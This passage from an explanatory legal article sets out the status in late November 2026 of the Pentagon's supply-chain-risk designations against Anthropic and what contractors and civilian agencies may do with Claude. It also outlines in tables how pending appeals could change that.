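No settlement or withdrawal of the designation had become public by late November.

### What agencies and contractors may do now

The practical situation has hardly changed since April 8, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's declaration would stay in place while the California court blocked the broader government ban. Two judgments have since replaced that temporary arrangement.

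| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The President's post | Blocked by the California injunction | Civilian agencies covered by the injunction may use Claude and may not drop it because of the post |
| Ban on commercial activity in the Hegseth post | Canceled | Military contractors may do business with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation | Canceled | No exclusion from national security systems under this section |
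| Section 4713 designation | In force | Excludes Anthropic from Pentagon purchases and from work under Pentagon contracts |

The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, as Huamani reported after the September ruling. Judge Lin found the Pentagon's removal order unlawful because it relied on the Hegseth post and the section 3252 designation. But she was not reviewing the section 4713 designation, which gives the Pentagon a separate legal basis for excluding Claude.

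A contractor should not use Claude to perform a Pentagon contract, but it may use Claude for other customers and its own business. It should also not use Claude to write weapons software, because the Justice Department's assurance on that point, which Wiley summarized, applied only to the section 3252 designation.

Some contractors may decide to go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping could make sense for a company that works almost only for the Pentagon and would struggle to keep Claude out of particular projects. A company with many civilian customers would give up a tool it may lawfully use for them.

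A civilian agency may buy Claude. The panel's reading would make it easier for an agency to exclude Anthropic under section 4713, because the agency would not have to suspect the company of bad intentions.

### What the next rulings could change

| Possible event | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The D.C. Circuit refuses to rehear the case | The exclusion continues, and Anthropic has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case |
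| The full court agrees to rehear it | The court normally cancels the panel's judgment, but the exclusion continues unless the court also suspends it |
| The full court adopts Judge Henderson's reading | The court probably cancels the exclusion |
| The full court finds only a procedural error | The exclusion may continue while the Pentagon corrects the error, as in *Hesai* |
| The Ninth Circuit reverses the ruling on section 3252 | The Pentagon regains a designation that adds little while the broader one stands |
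| The Ninth Circuit reverses the ruling on the President's post | Civilian agencies may again have to stop using Claude |

If Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon could still use its ordinary powers to avoid Claude. But the formal finding against Anthropic would be gone, and contractors would no longer face a single exclusion covering all their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon can also end the exclusion without a court ruling, and the first annual review under section 4713 is due around March 2027.
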